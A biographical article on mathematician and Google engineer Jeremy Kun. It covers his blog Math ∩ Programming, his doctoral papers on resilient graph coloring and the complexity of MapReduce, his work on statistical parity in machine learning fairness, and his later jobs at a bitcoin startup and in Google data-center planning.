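# The career of Jeremy Kun, mathematician, author and Google engineer

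## Mathematics studies, the start of the blog and the doctorate, 2007–2016

Jeremy Kun is a mathematician who writes the blog Math ∩ Programming (∩ means "intersection") and wrote the book *A Programmer's Introduction to Mathematics* (2018). Kun is now a staff software engineer at Google, on a team that builds tools for fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run programs on data without decrypting it. One of these tools is HEIR, an open-source compiler (a program that translates code from one form into another). The main source for the student years is Kun's own recollections, written in 2016.

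Kun began studying computer science at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in 2007 and later planned to add mathematics as a second major. But California was in a budget crisis, and the state university system banned double majors a few weeks before Kun tried to apply. An official of the engineering college suggested an accelerated master's in computer science. Kun replied that more mathematics would be more useful, and switched departments. Kun's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics in 2011, with a minor in computer science.

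Kun spent the fall of 2010 abroad with the Budapest Semesters in Mathematics program, taking five hard courses, and remembers it as the time when mathematics started to make sense. Cal Poly felt slow afterwards. Kun's senior project was an attempt at an old problem in group theory that, in retrospect, no researcher cared about, and Kun later called the attempt embarrassing. Kun applied to only five graduate schools, more or less at random, and got into the University of Illinois at Chicago (UIC). Google and Facebook turned down Kun's job applications the same year, so Kun went to UIC.

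### The blog

Kun started the blog Math ∩ Programming alone in June 2011, before moving to Chicago. Kun's stated reason was learning too many good things that nobody at parties wanted to hear about. A typical post explains a piece of mathematics in depth and then implements it in working code. Kun describes the intended reader as Kun "two years earlier", and tries to give that reader the clear explanation that nobody had provided at the time. The posts also record things Kun tends to forget. By the spring of 2012, Kun was using the blog as an excuse to learn new subjects, including Fourier analysis.

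Kun's blog had few readers at first. In its first year, 150 page views was a lot for one day, and the first regular readers came only after one of Kun's former computer science professors added the blog to an aggregator. In the fall of 2012, an article on Kolmogorov complexity (roughly, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text) reached the front page of Hacker News, a news site for programmers. In May 2013 the blog held the site's top spot for a whole day and drew about 65,000 views, a record that still stood three years later. By February 2017 the blog had 236 posts, averaging 2,000 words, and more than 3.5 million page views. These figures come from Kun.

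The blog helped Kun professionally well before that. When Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory interviewed Kun for a summer internship, the interviewers glanced at the résumé and the blog and asked only one technical question, whether Kun knew linear algebra. Later, companies wrote to Kun about jobs roughly every two months. Kun attributes the blog's success to its filling a niche, since programmers both fear and fetishize certain parts of mathematics.

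### The doctorate under Reyzin

Kun began at UIC in the fall of 2011 with five courses a semester. For graduate algebra alone, he had about 30 exercises a week, which took some 15 pages to write up.

That load is normal for mathematics. As Kun describes it, a doctorate in the subject takes four to five years and requires one journal paper. Students spend the first year or two almost entirely on coursework, pass their preliminary exams by the end of the second year and only then find an advisor, often after a "reading course" in which a professor introduces one student to a field. Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can solve and how much time and memory they need. Its students typically publish three or four conference papers, usually shorter than journal papers, because conferences are the field's main place of publication. Conference papers do not count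 in mathematics. Kun was in a mathematics department and, in 2012, did not yet know about this difference. He was dividing his time between algebraic topology and computational learning theory.

Kun met Lev Reyzin, then a new professor at UIC, in the spring of 2013, almost two years after the blog began. They were at a reading seminar on game theory, where Kun brought up the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Reyzin asked whether Kun wanted to talk about research. Kun said yes but did nothing about it until a fellow student, Brian Powers, proposed a project for the three of them. The project led to Kun's first real publication, a 2013 conference paper on games in which players do best by choosing differently from their neighbors. Kun soon decided that the results were not very impressive. By the end of the summer of 2013, Reyzin was Kun's advisor.

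Reyzin met with his students for one hour a week per project, or to discuss ideas when no project was under way. Kun averaged about two hours a week in these meetings. Students could start projects themselves and drop topics they disliked without bad feeling, and Kun felt treated more as a colleague than as a subordinate. Reyzin made it clear that he would support any career Kun chose, inside or outside universities, and gave him advice even when Kun was likely to ignore it.

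Kun spent summers at national laboratories. Kun's résumé lists an internship at Livermore in 2012 and one at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense laboratory near Boston, in 2013. Kun's recollections place both in the summer of 2012, but the résumé must be right. Kun continued to work for Lincoln part time from Chicago for another year and a half, and the pay replaced a teaching job. Reviewers at applied conferences responded poorly to the research, which was on learning good representations of graphs from data. Some of them asked for work that the paper already contained. Kun admits a fairer objection, that several design choices were arbitrary and the team could prove little about them. Through a workshop talk on the project, Kun met Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who introduced Kun to research on fairness in machine learning.

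### Resilient coloring

Much of theoretical computer science concerns how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one. In the problem 3-SAT, for example, the input is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, each of the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to satisfy all of them at once. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but finding one by trying every possibility takes up to $2^n$ attempts for $n$ variables, a number that doubles with each new variable. Researchers write P for the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps such as $n^2$ or $n^3$) and NP for those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time.

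3-SAT is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving it, and most researchers believe none exists. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives two reasons: many people have tried and failed to find one, and, more persuasively, a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem in NP. To show that another problem is NP-hard, one gives a reduction, a quick translation of 3-SAT into that problem.

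Graph coloring with three or more colors is another classic NP-hard problem. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges, and a $k$-coloring gives each vertex one of $k$ colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. Exam scheduling is a coloring problem in which the vertices are exams, an edge joins two exams that share a student, and the colors are time slots.

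Some graphs, though, have slack. The timetable would still work if a few more students signed up for clashing exams. In *On Coloring Resilient Graphs*, Kun and Reyzin (2014) asked how much slack a graph needs before it becomes easy to color. They call a graph $r$-resiliently $k$-colorable if adding any $r$ new edges leaves it $k$-colorable. Such a graph has a $k$-coloring by definition, so the problem is to find one.

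A small example for three colors is a triangle with vertices A, B and C, plus a separate vertex D. A, B and C must all have different colors. The only edges that can be added connect D to the triangle. If any two are added, such as D–A and D–B, D can still have the same color as C. If all three are added, D is connected to vertices of all three colors, so the graph needs a fourth. The original graph is therefore 2-resiliently 3-colorable but not 3-resiliently 3-colorable.

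The easy case has a short proof. Suppose a graph stays $k$-colorable after any $k(k-1)/2$ new edges are added, which is three edges for three colors and six for four. Then every vertex has at most $k-1$ neighbors. If a vertex had more, joining $k$ of them to each other would take at most $k(k-1)/2$ edges and create $k+1$ vertices all joined to one another, which would need $k+1$ colors. One can therefore color the graph greedily, taking the vertices in any order and giving each one of the $k$ colors that none of its neighbors has.

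The paper's main theorem is that finding a 3-coloring is NP-hard even for graphs that stay 3-colorable after any one edge is added. The proof first combines a 3-SAT formula with a copy that uses new variables, requiring at least one of the two to hold. In standard form, the combined formula has clauses of six literals each. If the original formula can be satisfied, so can the combined one, even after any one variable is fixed, because the other copy is unaffected.

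Kun and Reyzin then turn the doubled formula into a graph. A pair of vertices represents each variable or its negation, and both vertices are joined to a shared gray vertex, so each must be black or white. Two matching colors mean "true" and two different colors mean "false", a device from the earlier paper with Powers. Each truth value has two possible colorings, so if an added edge rules out one, the other is usually still available. At worst the new edge forces the value of a single variable, and the formula can still be satisfied. A formula with no solution yields a graph that needs at least four colors. Anyone who could quickly color 1-resilient graphs could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

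For three colors, the only case Kun and Reyzin could not settle is that of graphs that stay 3-colorable when any two edges are added. The gap between the hard and easy cases widens as the number of colors increases. With ten colors, the problem is easy at 45 new edges, and it is hard at seven if a variant of an unproved conjecture by Subhash Khot is true. Satisfiability has no such gap. When each condition has $k$ parts, the problem stays NP-hard even if the formula remains satisfiable however any $k-1$ variables are fixed. No formula can meet this requirement for $k$ variables, because fixing the $k$ variables in one condition can make every part of it false.

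One or two conferences rejected the paper before another accepted it in 2014. That conference was in Budapest, and according to Kun, the talk went badly.

### The complexity of MapReduce

Kun's next project began when he and two other students, Benjamin Fish and Ádám Lelkes, heard a talk on MapReduce. Excited by it, they brought in Reyzin and György Turán, a complexity theorist at UIC. MapReduce, which Google and Yahoo put into wide use, is a way of programming very large clusters of machines. Data are represented as pairs of a key and a value. In each round, a "mapper" handles every pair separately and produces new pairs, the system groups these by key, and a "reducer" processes each group. For example, to count how often each word appears in a huge text, the mapper makes each word a key and the reducer adds up the entries under it.

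Theorists are interested in the machines' limits. On an input of size $n$, each machine has memory of only about $n^c$ for some $c$ below 1, so no machine can hold the whole input, and reducers cannot communicate with one another within a round. Communication between rounds is the main bottleneck, so programmers try to keep the number of rounds small.

Howard Karloff and two colleagues had defined a formal model of MapReduce in 2010. In *On the Computational Complexity of MapReduce* (2014), Fish, Kun and colleagues found that the definition was too broad because it allowed a different program for each input length. Each program could have the answer for its length built in, so the model could "solve" problems that no computer can solve, including a version of the halting problem. They fixed the definition by requiring one program for all lengths.

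Their first result is that any computation that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as matching a text against a search pattern, can be done in a fixed number of rounds. One example is checking whether a long string of bits contains an even number of 1s. In the first round, the string 110100101 is split into the blocks 110, 100 and 101, and each goes to a different machine. The later machines don't have the count from earlier blocks, so each works out its answer for both an even and an odd count. The first and third blocks have two 1s each and leave the parity unchanged, while the second has one and flips it. In the second round, a single machine combines these answers in order. The count starts even, stays even after the first block, and is odd after the second and third.

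Fish and colleagues then extended it to every problem that an ordinary computer can solve with memory growing more slowly than $\log n$. Each machine now tabulates what would happen for every possible state of that memory. Because the memory is so small, each table takes up only about $n^{1/3}$, so all $\sqrt{n}$ tables still fit on one machine.

At $\log n$ memory, the method runs into a well-known open problem. An ordinary computer with that much memory can tell whether a network is connected, but nobody knew whether MapReduce could do so in a fixed number of rounds. The authors described their result as the most general possible without a breakthrough on that question. *Massively Parallel Algorithms and Hardness for Single-Linkage Clustering Under $\ell_p$-Distances* (2017) cites their work, as does *A Conditional Lower Bound on Graph Connectivity in MapReduce* (2019), which takes up the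 connectivity problem.

The paper's other main result asks whether more resources buy more power. Suppose a MapReduce program gets $n^\alpha$ rounds and $n^\beta$ time per machine in each round. Fish and colleagues showed that for any such budget there is an exponent $\gamma$, at most a constant times $\alpha+\beta$, with two consequences:

- Some problem is out of reach on the budget but solvable in $n^\gamma$ rounds, even if each machine gets only constant time per round.
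- Some problem is out of reach on the budget but solvable in one round if each machine gets $n^\gamma$ time.

Both statements assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant $c>0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps. The proof pads the inputs with zeros so that the running time becomes polynomial in their length. If $c$ were 1/4, for example, each 3-SAT input could be padded to a total length $N$ of about $2^{0.11n}$. Trying every assignment takes $2^n$ steps, which is less than $N^{10}$, and needs little memory. A method that ran in $N^2$ steps, about $2^{0.22n}$, would beat the assumed minimum of $2^{0.25n}$, so the padded problem takes more than $N^2$ steps and at most $N^{10}$. A second lemma extends such gaps to MapReduce by showing that MapReduce can simulate an ordinary linear-memory computation at one step per round, and that a single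 computer can simulate a whole MapReduce program in about $n^{\alpha+\beta+2}$ steps.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for $n$ variables as roughly $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, with an exponent that eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's method with no human input. A month later, Cook reported a simpler disproof in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

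The hierarchy theorem still holds as an if-then statement, but its assumption is now false, so it gives no reason to think that extra rounds or time add power. Nobody has shown that they don't, since, as Computational Complexity points out, the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. There is no practical effect, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

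The rest of the paper did not use ETH, so the repaired model, the constant-round results and the lemma on imitation still stand. The lemma also implies that if MapReduce is allowed any polynomial number of rounds, proving that more time per machine solves more problems would settle a major open question, by showing that some problems in P need more than logarithmic memory.

The hierarchy may still follow from a weaker assumption. Fish and colleagues noted that their proof needs only some problem with the right time bound. They proposed using a harder problem than 3-SAT, deciding whether a logical formula is true when its variables come with "for every" and "there exists". If that problem needs $2^{cn}$ time for some $c>0$, both parts of the theorem follow as before. A fast method for these formulas would give one for 3-SAT, but not necessarily the reverse, so the October algorithms do not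 refute this weaker assumption, which is also unproven.

Kun recalls that one reviewer of the paper for PODC, a distributed computing conference, sent back a one-line verdict and sentences copied from the abstract. The paper finally appeared at another conference, the International Symposium on Distributed Computing, in Tokyo in October 2015.

### The dissertation

Because Kun had published steadily, Reyzin said fairly early that Kun could graduate whenever ready. The dissertation, "Graphs, New Models, and Complexity", is a polished version of four earlier papers on loosely related themes. Kun singles out one of them, "Network Installation Under Convex Costs", written with Alexander Gutfraind, Lelkes and Reyzin. In the fall of 2014, Gutfraind, then a postdoctoral researcher, ended a seminar talk with a conjecture about an optimization problem on graphs. The four went up to Reyzin's office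 to prove it, but after an hour and a half Kun disproved it. Kun defended the dissertation on March 4, 2016, and left academia for a startup.

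## Research on fairness in machine learning, 2015–2016

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Kun had met through the Lincoln Laboratory project, was then a professor at the University of Utah. Their attempts at joint research came to nothing, but Kun took up a subject Venkatasubramanian had introduced, how to prevent discrimination by programs that learn from data. In early 2015 he started a project on it with Benjamin Fish and Ádám Lelkes, fellow students and his co-authors on the MapReduce paper.

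*Fair boosting*, the first version of Fish, Kun and Lelkes's paper, covered one learning algorithm and one census dataset. Kun presented it in July 2015 at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Lille, France. The three then added two more algorithms and two more datasets, and a data mining conference accepted the longer paper, *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* (2016).

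### The July post and its consequences

Two days after the talk, Kun explained the problem on Math ∩ Programming. He gave the example of a bank that advertises high-interest loans online and lets an algorithm choose the ad each visitor is most likely to click. The algorithm learns from past clicks, and poor people, many of them from racial minorities, have fallen for such ads more often than others. An algorithm built only to get clicks may therefore steer black visitors toward bad loans.

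Kun argued that hiding race from an algorithm doesn't prevent it from discriminating. If other facts in the data correlate with race, the algorithm can infer race from them, since its purpose is to find correlations. He was responding to Miles Wernick, an engineer who had worked with the Chicago police on a "heat list" of likely offenders and defended it by saying that it used no racial or neighborhood information. Kun wanted Wernick to prove mathematically that the program did not discriminate, but conceded that this was a bit naive because fairness had no accepted definition.

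The post brought some press coverage and a request for a television interview, which Kun passed on to Venkatasubramanian. The request may have been for the July 20 Al Jazeera America item listed in Venkatasubramanian's *Press for my research*, though Kun does not name the broadcaster.

In August, the news site The Conversation published Kun's *Beware! Big Data Is Not Free of Discrimination* (2015), which the World Economic Forum also published as *Do big data algorithms discriminate?* (2015). Kun added a warning from Moritz Hardt, a researcher at Google, that an algorithm can be wrong about every member of a minority and still look accurate overall if the minority is small and behaves differently from everyone else. Kun also described a conflict between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals. An employer who fills ten jobs by lottery gives every group the same chance, but an exceptionally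 talented applicant will probably lose. Hiring on qualifications alone preserves existing gaps. Kun thought the easiest way to make progress was for businesses to share their data, since researchers had no common benchmarks for comparing methods.

That October, the organizers of a conference on civil rights in Washington invited Kun, Venkatasubramanian and a few others to represent the technical side. Kun doesn't name the event, but the month, city and guests match Data & Society's *Data & Civil Rights* (2015), held at the Newseum on October 27. Data & Society's *A New Era of Policing and Justice* (2015) describes the meeting as invitation-only and held under the Chatham House Rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not who said it. Kun recalls police chiefs, software lobbyists, Black Lives Matter activists and someone from Taser, and felt at times that people were ganging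 up on the police and the companies. Kun found the meeting eye-opening but did not feel able to contribute much.

### Statistical parity

Kun's post of October 2015 examined one mathematical definition of fairness. Statistical parity requires that a protected group receive the favorable outcome at the same rate as everyone else. Kun's example is a bank that lends less often to people with teal hair. If 30% of other people get loans, roughly 30% of teal-haired people must get them too. Write $S$ for the protected group and $h(x)=1$ if the rule $h$ gives person $x$ the favorable outcome. The bias of the rule is then

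$$B = \Pr[h(x)=1 \mid x \notin S] - \Pr[h(x)=1 \mid x \in S].$$

Zero means parity, and a positive number means that the protected group does worse.

A useless rule can pass this test. On census data, Kun tried a rule that predicts a high income for people whose country of origin is India and a low one for everyone else. Its bias against women is only 0.3 percentage points, because it predicts a high income for hardly anyone of either sex.

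A bank could also game the definition, and Kun gave two examples from a paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. A bank might lend to a few teal-haired people who obviously can't repay, then cite their defaults as a reason to refuse others. Or it might turn down one highly creditworthy applicant with ordinary hair so that it can tell rejected teal-haired applicants that it refused even her.

Parity also doesn't determine which members of the group should get the loans. If past discrimination has corrupted the records, a rule must contradict some of them to reach parity, but the records don't show which ones to contradict. Kun also raised the possibility that a group really is less creditworthy. The obvious reply, Kun wrote, is that if a society still protects the group by law, it has made parity the correct goal by definition.

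### Shifting the threshold

Fish, Kun and Lelkes looked for a way to reach parity with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Their main dataset describes 48,842 American adults from the 1994 census, and the task is to predict who earns more than \$50,000. In the data, 30.38% of the men and 10.93% of the women do, a bias of 19.45 percentage points. Raising the women's rate to the men's would require relabeling about 3,150 of the 16,192 women as high earners, or 6.4% of all the records. Reaching parity this way would therefore give even an otherwise perfect program an error rate of 6.4%.

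AdaBoost, the algorithm in their first version, offers a way to choose which women to move. It combines many crude rules into one classifier. Fish and colleagues used 20 rules, each a single yes-or-no test on one feature. Rule $h_t$ votes +1 or −1 with weight $\alpha_t$, and the weighted average of the votes is the classifier's confidence:

$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \frac{\sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)}{\sum_t \alpha_t}.$$

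Normally, AdaBoost predicts a high income when this score is above zero. A score near zero means the rules conflict, and on the census data the wrong predictions cluster there. Among women, "low" predictions are therefore most doubtful for those scoring just below zero.

The method has three steps:

1. Train the classifier as usual and compute everyone's score.
2. Lower the threshold for the protected group from 0 to $-\lambda$, and leave it at 0 for everyone else.
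3. Choose the $\lambda$ that makes the two groups' rates of favorable predictions match on the training data, with the least error.

The new rule is

$$h_\lambda(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \in S \text{ and } \mathrm{conf}(x) \ge -\lambda, \\ \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{conf}(x)) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three rules have weights 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first votes yes while the others vote no. The score is 0.4 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.2. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, a woman with this score gets the favorable prediction but a man does not.

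Because $\lambda$ is applied only after training, a user can compare many trade-offs between bias and error without retraining. The method works with any algorithm that produces a confidence score, and Fish and colleagues also applied it to two other standard classifiers, logistic regression and support vector machines. For AdaBoost, they proved a bound on the error for new data. The usual guarantee holds if the shift is small, but a larger shift weakens it in proportion to the share of protected people it moves whose scores were clearly negative.

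### Resilience to random bias

The team randomly split each dataset into parts for training, model selection and testing, and averaged the results of ten such experiments. On the census data, the shifted threshold raised AdaBoost's error from 15.3% to 18.2% and cut its bias from 18.6 points to 0.1.

Fish and colleagues also tried a deliberately silly method, random relabeling. It changes randomly chosen women's predictions from "low" to "high", with the probability set so that the expected bias is zero. They compare this to closing a pay gap by giving raises to randomly chosen women. Random relabeling cut the bias to 0.9 points with an error of 20.8%, while a published method, Learning Fair Representations, had reached 0.2 points with an error of 23.0%. If random relabeling can compete on both bias and error, those two measures are not enough to identify a fair method.

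Fish and colleagues therefore proposed a third measure, resilience to random bias. Real data don't show which records are the product of discrimination, so they added discrimination of their own and checked whether an algorithm could undo it. Each person gets a new feature $b$, set by a coin flip and unrelated to income, and the people with $b=0$ become an artificial protected group. Within this group, each favorable label changes to unfavorable with probability $\eta$, which was 0.2 in the experiments. The algorithm learns from the corrupted labels $\tilde{l}$, and its score is the share of the group's originally favorable labels $l$ that its classifier $h$ gets right:

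$$\mathrm{RRB}_\eta = \Pr[h(x,b)=l(x) \mid b=0,\ l(x)=1].$$

The research tested AdaBoost on census data. One method, "random massaging", flips labels in the training data instead of the predictions. Another, "fair weak learning", picks each of the simple rules that AdaBoost combines for low bias as well as low error.

| Method | Error | Bias (points) | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 15.3% | 18.6 | 0.437 |
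| Random relabeling | 20.8% | 0.9 | 0.466 |
| Random massaging | 18.6% | 3.8 | 0.441 |
| Fair weak learning | 18.6% | 6.8 | 0.517 or 0.432 |
| Shifted threshold | 18.2% | 0.1 | 0.546 |

The measure distinguishes the shifted threshold from the lottery, as intended. But it covers only people who deserve the favorable outcome, so a rule that gives everyone in the group that outcome would score a perfect 1. It makes sense only alongside error and bias. Fish and colleagues call it a minimum requirement for fairness, not a sufficient one.

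### Weak points in the evidence

The paper gives two figures for fair weak learning, one in its summary of resilience scores and the other in its detailed results. With 0.517 the method comes second, and with 0.432 it does worse than unmodified AdaBoost. The only other mismatch in these scores is a small one, for random relabeling with a support vector machine.

The results for the third dataset, 3,653 single people from a marketing survey, have a more serious problem. The authors identify logistic regression with a shifted threshold as the best method there, with an error of 27.45%, a bias of 0.34 points and a resilience of 0.8596. All three figures are identical to those for AdaBoost on the German data, and the resilience is more than twice that of any other method on the survey, so they look like a copying mistake. Random relabeling is meant to bring the expected bias to zero, but it more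 than doubled AdaBoost's bias on this dataset, and the authors do not explain why.

The German data cover 1,000 borrowers, with people under 25 as the protected group. Here the lottery had lower error than the shifted threshold (24.3% against 27.5%) and marginally higher resilience (0.863 against 0.860), but it left more bias. Fish and colleagues considered the dataset too small to support a significant conclusion.

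Kun and his coauthors could not get the code for rival methods, so they used published figures and could not measure those methods' resilience. One rival, a decision tree method from 2010, had a lower error than theirs on the census data, at 16.0% with a bias of 0.9 points. They discounted this result because the rival's bias had a standard deviation of 0.015. They wrote that their own standard deviation was at least ten times smaller, but their results put it between 0.007 and 0.011.

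The most serious problem is that Kun and his co-authors measured accuracy against labels they assumed to be biased. They also assumed that no part of the income gap had a legitimate explanation, such as differences in working hours. If both assumptions are right, some of the added "errors" are corrections. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) make this point more generally in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*. They model a world in which traits such as sex have no causal effect on the outcome, and show that fairness and accuracy no longer conflict there. The census has no labels from such a world, so nobody can say how many of the extra errors were real mistakes.

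### The dispute over parity

In a 2016 blog post, Hardt criticized statistical parity. Hardt argued that a company can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in another, as long as it selects from both at the same rate. This can happen without malice when there is little data on a minority. Hardt also objected that parity rules out even a program that perfectly predicts who will buy a product, if interest in the product differs between groups.

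Fish and colleagues had already accepted that parity permits some unfair results, and had designed their resilience measure to address this. They avoided the other objection by assuming that the difference between groups was unjust.

Foulds and Pan defended parity in the 2020 paper *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* They disagree with Hardt's verdict, which they quote, that any paper using parity as a general measure of fairness is "fundamentally flawed". They argue that parity should reduce accuracy when the labels record unfair treatment. Their example is the screening program that St George's, a London medical school, used in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The program agreed closely with the school's selection panel and reproduced the panel's discrimination against women and racial minorities. To the objection that parity allows careless or malicious selection, they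 reply that no single definition can prevent every abuse and that people should check what a system actually does.

They don't recommend parity everywhere. It is the wrong measure if the groups differ for legitimate reasons or if a third factor explains the gap. In 1973, for instance, Berkeley's graduate school admitted men at a higher rate than women largely because women applied to more selective departments. When the cause is unknown but there is good reason to suspect injustice, they would enforce parity because they think advantaged groups can better withstand the harm of a mistake. That is a moral judgment, and someone who puts individual merit first may reject it. Hardt accepted that parity suits some applications. Much of the disagreement is therefore about why groups differ in a particular case, and the resilience test can't settle that because it uses a known bias that its creators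 added.

### Later tests of threshold adjustment

Hardt preferred an alternative he developed with Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, which equalizes error rates. Among people who merit the favorable outcome, each group should receive it equally often, and the same should hold among people who don't merit it. Their method also sets a separate threshold for each group after training. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it.

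Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, checked such claims by training 11,000 models on six datasets. Earlier comparisons had often been unfair, because a new method might start from a better underlying model or equalize error rates only approximately. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt dropped the fairness requirement from each finished model and reset its thresholds for accuracy alone. They then adjusted the group thresholds of the most accurate model to every level of fairness. It matched or beat all the other methods they tested. Hardt was judging a method he had helped invent, and the tests covered only tabular data and equal error rates, not parity.

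Parity also has theoretical support. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that the best rule satisfying parity always uses a separate threshold for each group. Kun's team had used a rule of this form but moved only one group's threshold, so their rule was not necessarily the best one.

More recent comparisons mostly favor adjustment after training. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on artificial records generated to protect privacy and found such adjustments the most reliable, although they usually reduced accuracy moderately and one variant was erratic. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) found that combining these adjustments with fairness constraints during training generally gave results between those of the two methods alone.

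Improving fairness usually leaves some people worse off. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods on tabular data and found that gains for one group came with losses for another. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) looked at groups defined by several traits at once and found that threshold adjustment lowered accuracy for the worst-off group by 13.3 points. The loss was only 3.2 points when favorable and unfavorable cases counted equally, so much of it came from the choice of measure.

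*AdaFair* (2019) lists the 2016 paper among earlier fairness methods, and later studies have run larger tests similar to its resilience experiment. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023), Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn followed a 2019 model by Blum and Stangl, corrupting the training data but not the test data. Many standard fair classifiers degraded severely, but a few simple techniques held up, including giving some training examples more weight. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flipped favorable labels in the disadvantaged group, as Kun's team had, and found this much more harmful to fairness than having too few examples from the group. When a fifth of those labels were flipped, the rate Kun's team had used, leaving the group out of the training data altogether was better for fairness than including it.

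## A Bitcoin startup, data center planning and a first book, 2016–2022

### The choice in 2016

Kun had three options in early 2016. He had offers from Google and from 21 Inc., a San Francisco startup that built hardware and software for using bitcoin. Blair Sullivan of North Carolina State University had also tentatively offered him a postdoc, a temporary research job for people with new doctorates, after he spoke at her seminar. The universities where he most wanted a postdoc had all turned him down. Kun (2016) attributes these rejections to having no papers at top conferences, no topic on which he was a world expert and no insider to argue for him.

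Reyzin told Kun to go to North Carolina unless a better postdoc came up. He usually hedged such advice by saying he was biased because he had stayed in academia, but this time he barely wavered. Kun signed with 21 before the university had made its offer official.

Kun thought he had already grown in most of the ways academia could offer, and that more years there would only sharpen the same skills on narrower problems. The companies would also pay about twice as much as a postdoc, and he expected to spend four to six years in postdocs, moving every two years. The startup, 21, seemed more predictable than Google. Google told new employees what they would work on only after they had accepted, whereas 21's founders had a particular role in mind for Kun and described problems he found as intriguing as academic research. He knew he might need another job within two years, but he thought the Google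 offer and his blog made the risk acceptable.

### 21 Inc.

According to CoinDesk's *Meet Earn.com*, the company began with bitcoin mining, in which computers compete for newly issued coins, and raised \$116 million, but by October 2017 it had dropped its \$400 mining computer and renamed itself Earn.com to promote a service that paid people to answer emails. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase bought it the following April, as Hackett (2018) reported in *Coinbase Buys Bitcoin Startup Earn.com, Hires CEO as Chief Technology Officer*.

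Kun never got to do the mathematical work that had attracted him. In *The value of math is at the margins* (2020), a post in his newsletter Halfspace, he recalls rushing to launch a product, a website and a mobile app, then fixing bugs and dealing with customer feedback. In hindsight he found this obvious, because a startup needs a thousand basic things before it needs sophisticated mathematics. In a note added to his recollections in 2025, he called the job a bad decision and said he would have been much better off with either alternative.

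In *No Employees* (2026), Kun named two good things about the job: it taught him how venture capital works, and about four of his colleagues, not including the chief executive, were both competent and good people. About a year after Kun joined, the chief executive asked the staff to watch him on a live podcast, which drew four viewers, all of them his employees. He said on the podcast that if he could start over, he would hire no employees and run the company through self-executing contracts on a blockchain.

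Kun says on his website that he spent "almost two years" at the startup, while the 2025 note gives 18 months. Both figures appear slightly too high. In *Career update*, written for his newsletter in 2022, Kun says that July would have marked five years of planning work at Google, so he moved there in about July 2017, at most 16 months after defending his dissertation.

### Integer linear programs

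At Google, Kun joined the group that plans the growth and upkeep of the company's data centers. Much of this work uses integer linear programs. An integer linear program is a problem of choosing quantities, within limits, to make an objective as large or as small as possible. "Linear" means that the limits and the objective use only sums of the quantities, each multiplied by a fixed number, so ten servers cost ten times as much as one. "Integer" means that some or all of the quantities must be whole numbers.

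As an illustration with invented numbers, take a room with 24 kilowatts of power and six rack spaces. A dense server uses 6 kilowatts and one space, and does 5 units of work. A bulky server uses 4 kilowatts and two spaces, and does 4 units. With $x$ dense servers and $y$ bulky ones, the program is

$$\text{maximize } 5x+4y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 6x+4y \le 24,\quad x+2y \le 6,\quad x,y \in \{0,1,2,\dots\}.$$

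If fractions were allowed, the best plan would be 3 dense servers and 1.5 bulky ones, for 21 units of work. Rounding up to 2 bulky servers would take 26 kilowatts, which is too much, and rounding down to 1 gives only 19 units. The best plan with whole servers is 4 dense servers and no bulky ones, for 20 units.

A solver can prove this without trying every combination. It first ignores the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem easy, and gets an answer with 1.5 bulky servers. It then splits the problem into two cases. With two or more bulky servers, there is space for at most two dense ones, so the total is at most 18. With one or none, even a fractional plan reaches only 20.67, so no whole-number plan can beat 20. One split is enough here, but in a large program each case may need splitting again, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. Integer programming is NP-hard, like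 the coloring problems in Kun's doctoral work.

Real data centers pose problems of this kind. *Online Rack Placement in Large-Scale Data Centers* (Baxi, Cummings and colleagues, 2025) also uses an integer model to decide where racks should go. Google's programs minimized cost, and Kun's team first hoped to put everything into one of them. But Kun recalls in *NP-hard does not mean easy* (2023) that they soon reached the limits of what the best solvers could do in a reasonable time, such as 12 hours.

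Part of the trouble was that the numbers ranged from the cost of a single memory stick to the power use of all Google's data centers. A solver uses ratios between such numbers to choose where to search next. When a ratio falls below about $10^{-16}$, rounding errors can send the search in the wrong direction.

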